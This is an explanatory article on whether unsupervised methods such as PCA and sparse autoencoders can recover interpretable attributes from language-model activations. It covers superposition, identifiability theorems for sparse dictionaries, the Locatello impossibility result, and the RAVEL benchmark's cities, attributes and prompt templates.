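# Can unsupervised decomposition recover interpretable attributes? Supervised disentanglement benchmarks for neural network representations

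## What does it mean to separate attributes in a neural network's activations?

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, that the next layer takes as input. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. A single vector usually carries many properties of the input at once, so much of their work goes into splitting it into parts that carry one property each, which is called disentanglement. Some methods look for these parts using labels that people have attached to the inputs. Others use only the vectors, and the best known of these is the sparse autoencoder. It is unclear whether the parts found without labels will match properties a person would name.

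A prompt that mentions Paris may require a language model to supply the city's country, continent or language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests disentanglement with prompts like "Paris is in the continent of". The model it studies, Llama2-7B, computes a vector of 4,096 numbers, called an activation, for each word or word fragment at each of its 32 layers. Llama2-7B processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Paris" are the same whatever words follow. Later positions must therefore draw on the same activations at "Paris" whether the prompt calls for a country, a continent or a language.

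Country, continent and language are attributes of a city. For Paris, their values are France, Europe and French. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) defines an attribute as a function that assigns each input one value from a finite set.

### Why single neurons mix attributes

Attributes would be easiest to separate if each had its own neuron, where a neuron is one coordinate of the activation. But most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and it can arise in two different ways.

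The coordinates of an activation vector may be arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could multiply a model's word vectors by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer's weights. The model would behave exactly as before, with different numbers in every coordinate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this in two dimensions. If two quantities are stored along the two axes, each neuron carries one of them. If the arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both quantities, but their directions are still at right angles and rotating back restores the original arrangement. Coordinates have a special status only where the architecture gives them one, for instance by applying a non-linear function to each of them separately. The residual stream, the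 running vector to which every layer of a language model adds its output, is not designed this way, and Huang and colleagues took their activations from it.

The other way is superposition, in which a network stores more quantities than a layer has dimensions. A layer with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, so some of the quantities' directions must overlap. The term *factor* refers to such a quantity, a variable that generated the data or the activation. Researchers know the factors only in synthetic settings, where they chose the factors themselves.

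Shi and colleagues work through the case of three factors in a plane. Place three arrows of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃, where each f is the strength of a factor and is never negative. The inner product of h with a factor's arrow gives a reading of that factor's strength. If the first factor has strength 1 and the others are off, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference from the overlap between arrows. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them, so recovery is exact. With the first two factors on at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU recovers the right factors but at half their strength. With all three on at strength 1, the arrows cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with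 every factor off.

A network can store more factors than it has dimensions only when the factors are sparse, meaning that few are on at once. This works better in higher dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five factors in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important factors when the factors were dense, but stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon, when each factor was absent 90% of the time.

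These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones. The evidence from trained language models is less direct. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), as described by Shi and colleagues, found that individual neurons in the Pythia models responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated word sequences. A sum of three neurons picked out one compound almost perfectly. This looks like superposition, but the experiment did not show that the layer represented more factors than it had neurons.

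### Featurizers and features

If the neuron axes are the wrong axes, the natural step is to change them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define a featurizer as an invertible function that maps an activation into a new space, and a feature as a set of coordinates in that space. The function has to be invertible so that an experimenter can change the feature, map the result back to an ordinary activation and resume the model's computation from there. Entrants in a 2025 competition had to upload a trained featurizer, its inverse and a list of the coordinates they believed encoded the variable in question (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

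The definition covers most of what people have proposed. If the activation is left as it is, a feature can be a single coordinate, or neuron. If the space is rotated first, a single new coordinate corresponds to a direction in the original space. Several rotated coordinates together form a subspace, which suits an attribute like country better than a single line does, since a line would put all countries in one order. Some attributes may need a particular shape. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles within two-dimensional subspaces, though others dispute whether the circle is the basic unit or a by-product of several correlated one-dimensional factors. If the featurizer is a sparse autoencoder, the feature is a set of the autoencoder's units, which are called latents.

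The field uses the word "feature" more loosely than this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists neurons, directions, autoencoder units and circuit nodes among the things that interpretability papers call features, and Elhage and colleagues use the word for the stored quantities themselves. A feature in the geometric sense may not carry country, or anything else a person could name, so what it carries has to be tested by experiment.

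### Principal components and sparse autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest featurizer that needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a collection of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on until no dimensions are left. The result is a rotation, which can be undone without loss. But PCA can never return more directions than the layer has dimensions, and a direction of large variance need not correspond to a single attribute. Both problems arise with the three arrows in the plane. PCA returns only two axes for the three factors, and if the factors come on one at a time, equally often and equally strongly, the activations vary equally in every direction, so PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary.

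A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops the limit on the number of directions and asks for sparsity instead. Huang and colleagues trained one with 16,384 latents on the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama2-7B. In the basic version, which Makelov and colleagues set out, the SAE takes an activation a, computes latent values z and rebuilds the activation as â:

z = ReLU(E(a − c) + b)

â = Dz + c

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

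Each row of the encoder matrix E, with its entry in the bias b, determines whether a latent fires and how strongly. The matching column of the decoder matrix D is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstructed activation, and c is a constant offset. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latent values multiplied by λ, which the experimenter chooses; a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. The SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. The columns of D must have length 1. Otherwise, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, training could reduce the penalty by making the columns longer.

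We can compute a small forward pass by hand, using the three arrows from before as both the rows of E and the columns of D. We set c to zero, every entry of b to −0.2 and λ to 0.1, and the input is a = (2, 0.3).

- The inner products with the arrows are 2, −0.74 and −1.26.
- Adding the bias gives 1.8, −0.94 and −1.46.
- The ReLU leaves z = (1.8, 0, 0), so one latent out of three is active.
- The rebuilt activation is â = 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0).
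- The squared error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, and the loss is 0.31.

PCA would have preserved (2, 0.3) exactly, using two non-zero coordinates, whereas the SAE represents the activation with a single latent and loses a little of it. Huang and colleagues point out that an SAE is invertible only if its reconstruction error is zero, and that the larger the error, the less faithful the method is to the model it is supposed to explain.

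Cunningham and colleagues compared the two approaches on small Pythia models. They had a language model describe each latent from texts on which it fired, then scored how well the description predicted the latent's activity on other texts. SAE latents scored much higher than principal components in the early layers, but their lead over the alternatives had almost disappeared by the last layer. In a second experiment, a Pythia model had to complete a sentence with one of two names. The researchers swapped in values from a sentence with a different name, and needed to change fewer latents than principal components to shift the model's output by the same amount. Both results favour the SAE, but neither directly shows whether it separates country from language.

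### Readable, separate, used

A claim that the activation at the word "Paris" contains a "language feature" can mean that language is readable from the activation, that the feature encodes language separately from everything else, or that the model uses the feature when it answers. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

An attribute is readable if some decoder can predict its value from the activation. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with known values. A probe's success is limited evidence that the network learned the attribute, because Shi and colleagues note that even networks with random, untrained weights make a broad range of input properties linearly readable. A linear probe can also miss a readable attribute. If two sparse factors share one dimension and point in opposite directions, no linear decoder explains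 more than half the variance of either, while a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it when the factors are sparse enough.

Separating attributes requires more than reading each one accurately, as a toy activation with two coordinates shows. Let c be +1 for France and −1 for Japan, and let l be +1 for French and −1 for Japanese. Suppose the network stores them as h = (c − l, l), and later layers compute the country by adding the two coordinates and read the language from the second. Paris gives (0, 1) and Tokyo gives (0, −1). The second coordinate gives the language perfectly, but copying Tokyo's second coordinate into the activation for Paris produces (0, −1), which later layers read as Japan and Japanese. Changing only the language requires moving along the direction (1, −1), from (0, 1) to (2, −1), which later layers read as France and Japanese. The best direction for reading an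 attribute can therefore differ from the direction that changes it alone, even when everything is linear.

The goal has the same form in real models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, describes an edit that makes a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. Some pairs of attributes can't be separated this way, even in principle. A country determines its continent, so a model that places Paris in Japan and then answers "Asia" may just be consistent. Huang and colleagues concede that some attributes may not be fully separable in a given model.

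Whether a model uses a feature is a question about cause and effect, so testing it requires changing the feature and observing the output. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an older language model that could largely do without some of the information in its activations. A linear probe can predict parts of speech from those activations with over 97% accuracy, but when Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that such probes exploit, BERT's performance at predicting words hardly changed. RAVEL tests use with interchange interventions, which run the model on one input while setting the feature to the value it takes on another. Even then, the result holds only for the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues note that if an edit changes how often a model refuses on a set of prompts, this does not prove that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the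 edit will work on new attempts to get round it.

### What labels cannot find, and what they are needed for

A probe trained on country labels can find only country. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, relies on some chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. Nobody could label that structure, so no supervised method could be trained to find it. Cunningham and colleagues give a more ordinary and perhaps more persuasive example. Their SAEs contained one latent for the apostrophe in "they'll" and another for the apostrophe in "don't", a distinction few people would think to include in a list of attributes. If a method could reliably find such attributes from activations alone, researchers could use it to decide what to label.

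Unsupervised decomposition doesn't label the components it finds. To test PCA and SAEs, Huang and colleagues had to train a classifier on labelled attribute values to identify which components or latents made up the country feature. "Unsupervised" in their comparison therefore describes only how they built the featurizer.

The training loss cannot replace labels either. Karvonen and colleagues describe an SAE of unlimited width that activates a single latent on each input. It could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly, yet it would reveal nothing about how the model represents anything. Makelov and colleagues instead use labels to build a reference set of features, then measure the SAE against it. They acknowledge that an SAE might divide the activation in a useful way that does not follow the attributes people chose. A poor score may therefore mean that the method failed or that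 the labels missed what it found.

Separating attributes is difficult for reasons beyond measurement. Shi and colleagues stress that a decoder can recover the values of the factors accurately while the directions that carry them remain undetermined. Joshi and colleagues cite mathematical results, dating back to 1999, showing that unlabelled data cannot identify the underlying variables without assumptions about how those variables produce the data.

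## Can unlabelled data alone determine the attributes?

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data cannot determine its underlying factors without further assumptions. They then trained thousands of models on images to see how much this mattered in practice.

In their setting, a random process draws a list of independent factors z, such as the shape, colour and position of an object. A second process turns the factors into an observation x, such as an image. The learner receives many observations but never the factors. It has to return a representation in which changing one factor changes only one coordinate.

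### Why independence is not enough

Suppose there are two factors, z₁ and z₂, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) independently of the other. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

u₁ = 0.71z₁ − 0.71z₂

u₂ = 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂

A plot of many draws of (z₁, z₂) is a round cloud, which looks the same after rotation. So u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. But raising z₁ by 1 while holding z₂ fixed raises both u₁ and u₂ by 0.71.

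The images could have come from either of two processes. The first draws z and renders an image from it. The second draws u, rotates it back into z and renders the image from that. Both produce the same images with the same frequencies, so more images will not reveal which process generated the data. A learner that returns z has separated the factors if it was the first process and mixed them if it was the second.

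This might look like a quirk of the Gaussian, whose cloud happens to be round. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues shows that it isn't. Take any number of factors above one, and any distribution whose density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. The proof builds f in four steps:

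1. Replace each factor's value by its percentile, which gives independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian, which gives a round cloud.
3. Rotate the cloud with a matrix that has no zero entries, so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution.

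Two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 show the effect. The point (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0, 0) in the Gaussian cloud, stays there under the 45-degree rotation and returns to (0.5, 0.5). If only the first factor rises to 0.84, the Gaussian point is (1, 0), the rotated point is (0.71, 0.71) and the final point is (0.76, 0.76). Changing one factor therefore changes both new coordinates, even though the new coordinates fill the unit square as evenly as the original factors.

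### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns arbitrary processes, but real data may have structure that a learner can exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude only that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The model assumptions lead the learner to one solution, and the data assumptions make that solution the true one. Their proof covers only independent factors, whereas the attributes of a city, such as its country and language, are strongly dependent. They expect a similar result for dependent factors but do not prove it.

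Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older field that studies which assumptions are enough to determine the attributes from unlabelled data. Its linear version assumes that each observation is a fixed matrix times a list of independent, non-Gaussian components. Comon proved in 1994 that these components are then identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to reordering and rescaling.

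The rotation trick fails here, as an example with two factors shows. Suppose the factors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, so their plot is a filled square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on a corner. When the rotated coordinate u₁ takes its largest value, about 1.41, the other coordinate, u₂, can only be 0. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, and the learner can reject them. The function f in the theorem avoids this only by bending the tilted square back into an upright one, and linear mixing does not allow bending.

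Nonlinear ICA allows the mixing to take any form, but Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the independent components are then in general not identifiable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a longer version of the 2019 study, that researchers in nonlinear ICA have since turned to data with extra structure, such as observations ordered in time or sorted into groups. This structure can restore identifiability, but it is information that a set of separate examples does not contain.

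In superposition the mixing is linear, which is the favourable case. But there are more factors than dimensions, so no matrix can undo the mixing, and a different assumption has to replace independence.

### The image study of 2019

Locatello and colleagues tested variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which rebuilds images from a short code and does not rely on linear mixing. A VAE's encoder turns an image into a mean and a variance for each of a few coordinates (ten in this study). Its decoder rebuilds the image from random values drawn with those means and variances. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises codes that stray from independent standard Gaussians. One variant, the β-VAE, multiplies this penalty by a number β greater than 1. Others, such as FactorVAE, add a separate penalty on statistical dependence between the coordinates.

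The rotated pair u₁ and u₂ is just as independent as z₁ and z₂, so a penalty on dependence cannot by itself favour the right pair. A method that recovers the right pair would have to rely on something else, such as the network's architecture or regularities in the images.

The study trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets. Every model had the same architecture and optimiser. The images were simple and had known factors. They showed flat shapes, cars and toy objects, and one data set placed shapes against patches of Munch's *The Scream*. The 2020 version added photographs of a robotic arm and brought the total above 14,000 models.

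Scoring the models required labels. One score was the Mutual Information Gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues had proposed in 2018. It rests on mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For each factor, the experimenter finds the coordinate that reveals most about it and the runner-up, subtracts the second amount from the first, and divides by the factor's entropy, the number of bits needed to specify it fully. MIG is the average over the K factors:

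MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(best coordinate; zₖ) − I(second-best coordinate; zₖ)] / H(zₖ)

Suppose shape has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. The first coordinate determines the shape, so it carries 2 bits of information about it. The second only distinguishes the first two shapes from the last two, so it carries 1 bit. The gap for shape is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If a third coordinate determines colour and no other coordinate carries any information about it, the gap for colour is 1, and MIG, the average of the two gaps, is 0.75.

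Eastwood and Williams proposed DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) in the same year. The experimenter trains a predictor for each factor and records how important each coordinate is to its predictions. The disentanglement score measures how close each coordinate comes to serving a single factor. To score a coordinate, the experimenter converts its importances for the different factors into proportions and subtracts their entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, from 1. The overall score is the average across coordinates, weighted by each coordinate's total importance. Completeness measures how close each factor comes to relying on a single coordinate, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

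In the shape and colour example, DCI disentanglement is a perfect 1 because each coordinate encodes only one factor. MIG is 0.75 because, unlike DCI disentanglement, it penalises a factor for occupying two coordinates. MIG would also penalise an attribute like country, which may need a subspace of several dimensions. Locatello and colleagues found that the two metrics disagree on some real models too. Two models that looked about equally disentangled to the eye had MIG scores of 0.66 and 0.33 but DCI disentanglement scores of 0.77 and 0.94.

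On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights, among other things. In many cases, a run with a poor penalty strength beat one with a good penalty strength because it had a better seed. Locatello and colleagues chose the six penalty strengths for each method in advance, so some methods might have done better with other settings.

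Stronger penalties generally made the random values that the decoder receives less correlated, which was part of their purpose. But researchers use the encoder's means as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew.

Because scores varied so much from run to run, a user would want to train many models and keep the best, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to do this without labels. Reconstruction error and the other quantities available from training were not consistently related to the disentanglement scores. The team also tried using labels to choose settings on one data set and then applying those settings to another. In the 2020 figures, these settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model 59.6% of the time when the metric stayed the same, and 52.7% of the time when the metric changed too. The figure was 81.9%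 on the same data set with the same metric, but that requires labels for that data set. A researcher who trains hundreds of unsupervised models and uses labels to find the highest-scoring one to report has used supervision to select it.

The study is outdated as a guide to current methods. Its VAEs learned to represent small images from scratch, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) decomposes activations that another network has already learned, under a different assumption. But SAEs also depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features, and Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, compare this directly with the earlier findings on images.

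### How sparsity breaks the tie

If each of the two factors is exactly zero most of the time, a learner that favours few active coordinates will choose the original axes over the 45-degree rotation. When only one factor is on, the observation lies on one of the original axes, and the rotation moves it onto a diagonal. The rotated description fits the data equally well, but (1, 0), with one active coordinate, becomes (0.71, 0.71), with two, and the sum of the absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41. An SAE's sparsity penalty favours few active coordinates in this way, and its decoder is linear. The impossibility theorem does not strictly apply here either, because a factor that is exactly zero with positive probability has no density.

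When there are more factors than dimensions, sparsity is also needed to determine the code for each input. In the previous section's example of three arrows at 120 degrees, the activation (1, 0) is the first arrow with strength 1. Because the three arrows add up to zero, it is also the sum of all three with strengths 2, 1 and 1. Even someone who knew the arrows exactly would need sparsity as a reason to choose the first code. An SAE therefore has to recover both the dictionary of directions and the code for each input.

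Mathematicians studied this problem as sparse dictionary learning long before anyone applied it to language models. Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 adapt it to SAEs. They all assume that each activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions, but their other assumptions differ.

### How few factors must be on at once?

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most pessimistic answer. It analyses a simplified SAE that has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same matrix to encode and decode. Each true factor is zero with probability S, independently of the others. If the directions that share dimensions form opposing pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, using the true directions minimises the reconstruction error, but the SAE's code can still be wrong.

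In one of their examples, three factors share two dimensions. The first lies along one axis, and the second and third point in opposite directions along the other. When the true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest factor looks weaker than the first and the third appears absent. Strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 in opposite directions produce the same activation as 0.2 and 0, so a better encoder would not help.

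A second example uses three directions 120 degrees apart with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for which the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of the error comes from the encoder, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation, and the SAE misses the second of these two active factors.

Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit as S approaches 1, when an input almost never has more than one factor on. In that limit, the solution is also unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are factors. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on a small language model used 40 active latents per input. If activations contain anything like that many factors, the guarantee doesn't apply to those SAEs.

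Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow each activation to contain several factors, as long as that number stays below a constant while the total number of factors grows. They write the data as X = HV, where each row of V is a factor's direction and each row of H holds the non-negative strengths of the factors in one activation. They prove that X determines the directions up to order and scale, with an error that shrinks as the problem grows. The theorem still allows splitting, where another solution replaces one direction with several that add up to it.

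If the sparsity requirement is looser, other conditions must hold. Each factor must have a substantial average strength when it is on. There must be at least as many activations as factors, which is easy to satisfy with text. The directions must be nearly perpendicular, and any two factors must rarely occur together.

### Directions that stay distinct

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) state the requirement on directions differently in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that no input needs more than K active factors. They then require that, for every list of strengths v with at most 2K non-zero entries, the sum of the directions weighted by v has length at least γ‖v‖, for some fixed γ above zero. The limit is 2K because two lists with K non-zero entries each can differ in up to 2K entries. If the difference between two such lists gave a sum of length zero, both lists would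 produce the same activation and nobody could tell them apart.

The three arrows satisfy this condition for K = 1. The worst case with two non-zero entries is (1, 1, 0), which has length 1.41 and produces a vector of length 1, so γ is 0.71. The condition fails for K = 2 because strengths of (1, 1, 1) produce the zero vector. A dictionary that meets the condition comfortably is well conditioned. In thousands of dimensions, random directions are likely to meet it even when they far outnumber the dimensions, provided K is small.

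Peng and colleagues prove a uniqueness result for such a dictionary with M directions. They assume that every combination of K factors occurs in the data, with sufficiently varied strengths. Any other well-conditioned dictionary that reproduces all the activations exactly with K or fewer active directions per input must then have more than M directions and use K of them. A well-conditioned dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active directions on some input to reproduce the activations exactly.

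They explain the idea with an analogy to vocabulary. A person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree" and save a word. But to describe a tree standing alone, that person would have to add a second word meaning "no sidewalk", when "tree" would have been enough. The reason to have separate words is that trees and sidewalks sometimes appear apart.

### Factors that occur apart

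If two factors are always on together, no method that relies on sparsity can separate them, and each of these theorems has a condition to rule this out. Chen and colleagues require that the share of any factor's occurrences that also contain any other given factor be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of factors. With 10,000 factors, that means far below 1%. In their simulations, recovery dropped sharply as the largest share approached this threshold.

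City attributes violate this condition about as badly as possible. If a network has one factor for "in France" and another for "in Europe", and both are on for every French city, the share is 100%. Nearly all French cities are also French-speaking.

Peng and colleagues have a theorem for hierarchies of this kind, in which a parent factor is on whenever one of its children is. They prove that a large enough dictionary, trained with the right sparsity, contains latents that fire when the parent is on and others that fire when each child is on. The directions are another matter. Let e and f be the strengths of Europe and France, and let a_E and a_F be their directions. For any positive number λ,

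e·a_E + f·a_F = (e + λf)·a_E + f·(a_F − λa_E)

Both sides give the same activation, and on both sides the first term is active exactly when Europe is on and the second exactly when France is on. The data therefore do not determine how much of the Europe direction to subtract from the France direction. This ambiguity doesn't matter for detecting French cities, but it matters for an intervention, because removing the second term on the right-hand side also adds λf times the Europe direction, while removing the France term on the left does not.

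### What an SAE of limited size recovers

Nobody knows how many factors a language model uses, and an SAE may have far too few latents for them all. Peng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an SAE with too few latents recovers the most common factors rather than mixtures of factors. A factor is guaranteed to be recovered if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the factors that rank below the m most common, where m is the number of latents. If a factor's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed factors grows with the square root of m, so quadrupling the number of latents doubles the number of guaranteed factors. In their simulations, SAEs recovered many more factors than the bound guarantees, so it is probably loose.

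The result implies that larger SAEs should keep the directions that smaller ones found, and that SAEs trained on different texts should share directions. Researchers can check both predictions without knowing the true factors. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, while at most 15% of principal components did.

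This is good evidence that SAE directions are less arbitrary than one might expect from the image study. However, two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Such matches are very unlikely to occur by chance, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, but the matched directions can still differ considerably. Two SAEs could also agree on a direction because they share a bias.

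Peng and colleagues also compared single latents with labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of a latent's activations that fall on labelled cases with the share of labelled cases that activate it. At every level of the hierarchies, average agreement was highest in the two largest sizes, with 65,536 and 131,072 latents. For the prefix "a", agreement fell with size and then rose again, but this dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest. The number of active latents may therefore matter more here than the size of the dictionary. Like a probe's accuracy, these scores do not show that changing a latent would change only the matching attribute.

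### An encoder that can compute the code

A dictionary can be perfectly stable even when the codes are not. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary in which two different pairs of directions can produce the same activation. For example, suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and each input can have two active latents. The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, each with strength 1, and also of the last two, each with strength 0.75. Two SAEs could share this dictionary and reconstruct the activation exactly, yet have no active latent in common.

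This matters because identifiability here means that two training runs on the same data give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to the order and sign of the latents. This condition is weaker than recovering the true factors, but researchers can measure it on a real network. If two runs fail to meet it, at least one of them must have failed to recover the true factors.

Their positive theorem guarantees near-agreement under several conditions. Reconstruction error must be low on practically every input. For any two observed inputs, the latents active on either one must all have directions nearly perpendicular to one another. The latents must also occur in varied enough combinations that no two always appear together. Checking the classical condition would require testing every possible combination of latents, which is not feasible. The theorem's condition covers only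 combinations that occur in the data, so its guarantee does not extend to inputs from a different distribution.

The last condition is that whenever a set of latents is active together, their strengths can vary freely over some region instead of always changing together. After the paper had been accepted, Nelson and colleagues set out to verify their proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and found that their original version of this condition was too weak.

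The theorem also assumes that the encoder can find a good code. The usual SAE encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix once and then discards the small values. This can fail, as in the earlier example with strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, where a single step gives 0.3, 0 and 0. A better encoder takes several steps and feeds the current code back at each one to correct for the overlap between directions. With a ReLU and a suitable feedback matrix, the second step in this example gives 0.3, 0.15 and 0, the third gives 0.375, 0.15 and 0, and later steps approach the correct strengths.

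Nelson and colleagues tested these ideas by changing a standard SAE, the TopK SAE, in three stages. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest latent values, here 40. The first change, AbsTopK, keeps the values with the largest magnitude, positive or negative, so one latent can represent two opposite directions. The second adds a penalty that pushes directions towards right angles if they are active on similar inputs, and the third adds a five-step encoder. On artificial data, the five-step encoder made separate runs agree almost perfectly. The table gives their results for activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model.

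| SAE variant | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active latents | Sparse probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.909 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.906 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.907 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.908 |

The dictionary column gives the average cosine similarity between matched directions from two runs. The overlap column gives the share of latents active in either run that were active in both. This share was only about 40% with the standard TopK SAE and 63% with AbsTopK. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable codes, the reverse of what happened on artificial data. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining difficulty is in the optimisation, so a good solution may exist that training doesn't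 reliably reach.

Chen and colleagues address this last problem. They adjust each latent's bias during training to control how often it fires, and prove that a simplified form of this procedure finds the true directions. The proof assumes random Gaussian directions, fixed biases and the conditions on sparsity and co-occurrence described above. It therefore shows that training can succeed on data constructed to fit these assumptions, but does not establish whether a language model's activations fit them.

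### From sparse factors to country and language

None of these theorems shows that a language model contains sparse factors. Peng and colleagues state that their uniqueness result does not prove such factors exist, and that its strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the assumption that they do. Nelson and colleagues likewise do not claim that their SAEs recover a true generating process.

Even if the factors exist and an SAE finds them all, they may not be the attributes that people name. The last column of the table gives weak evidence of this. It shows sparse probing accuracy, which measures how well a few latents predict concepts that people chose in advance. Across the four variants, the overlap of active latents ranged from 38% to 63%, while probing accuracy stayed between 0.906 and 0.909, so more reproducible codes were no better at capturing the chosen concepts. However, the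 test may be too easy to reveal a difference, since all four variants scored above 90%.

Country is a single attribute with many values, whereas a sparse factor is either off or on with some strength. A perfect dictionary might contain one latent for France, another for Japan and so on, and the theorems provide no way to group them under "country".

The dictionary might also contain latents for individual cities instead of their attributes. Suppose the activation for Paris is the sum of three perpendicular directions of length 1, for France, Europe and French. The usual sparsity penalty is the sum of the latent values, so encoding Paris with three latents gives a penalty of 3. A single Paris latent pointing along the sum would have a value of 1.73, and so a lower penalty. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly. The uniqueness theorem does not rule out the Paris latent, because the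 theorem requires every combination of factors to occur, and no city is in both France and Asia. An SAE with many thousands of latents has room for a separate latent for each common city. Each of these cities would then need only one latent, and replacing the Paris latent with the Tokyo latent would change the country, continent and language at once.

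## How is the separation of attributes measured in a language model?

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) can detect features like the hypothetical Paris latent. The experimenter proposes a feature for one attribute and edits it while the model answers a question. The answer should change if the question is about that attribute and stay the same if it is about any other. MIB and SAEBench now include versions of the test.

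### The facts and the prompts

RAVEL covers five types of entity, and every entity has a value for every attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 | 60 |
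| Physical object | biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

The number of possible values varies widely by attribute. Texture has two, soft and hard, while the cities are in six continents and 158 countries. Each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense.

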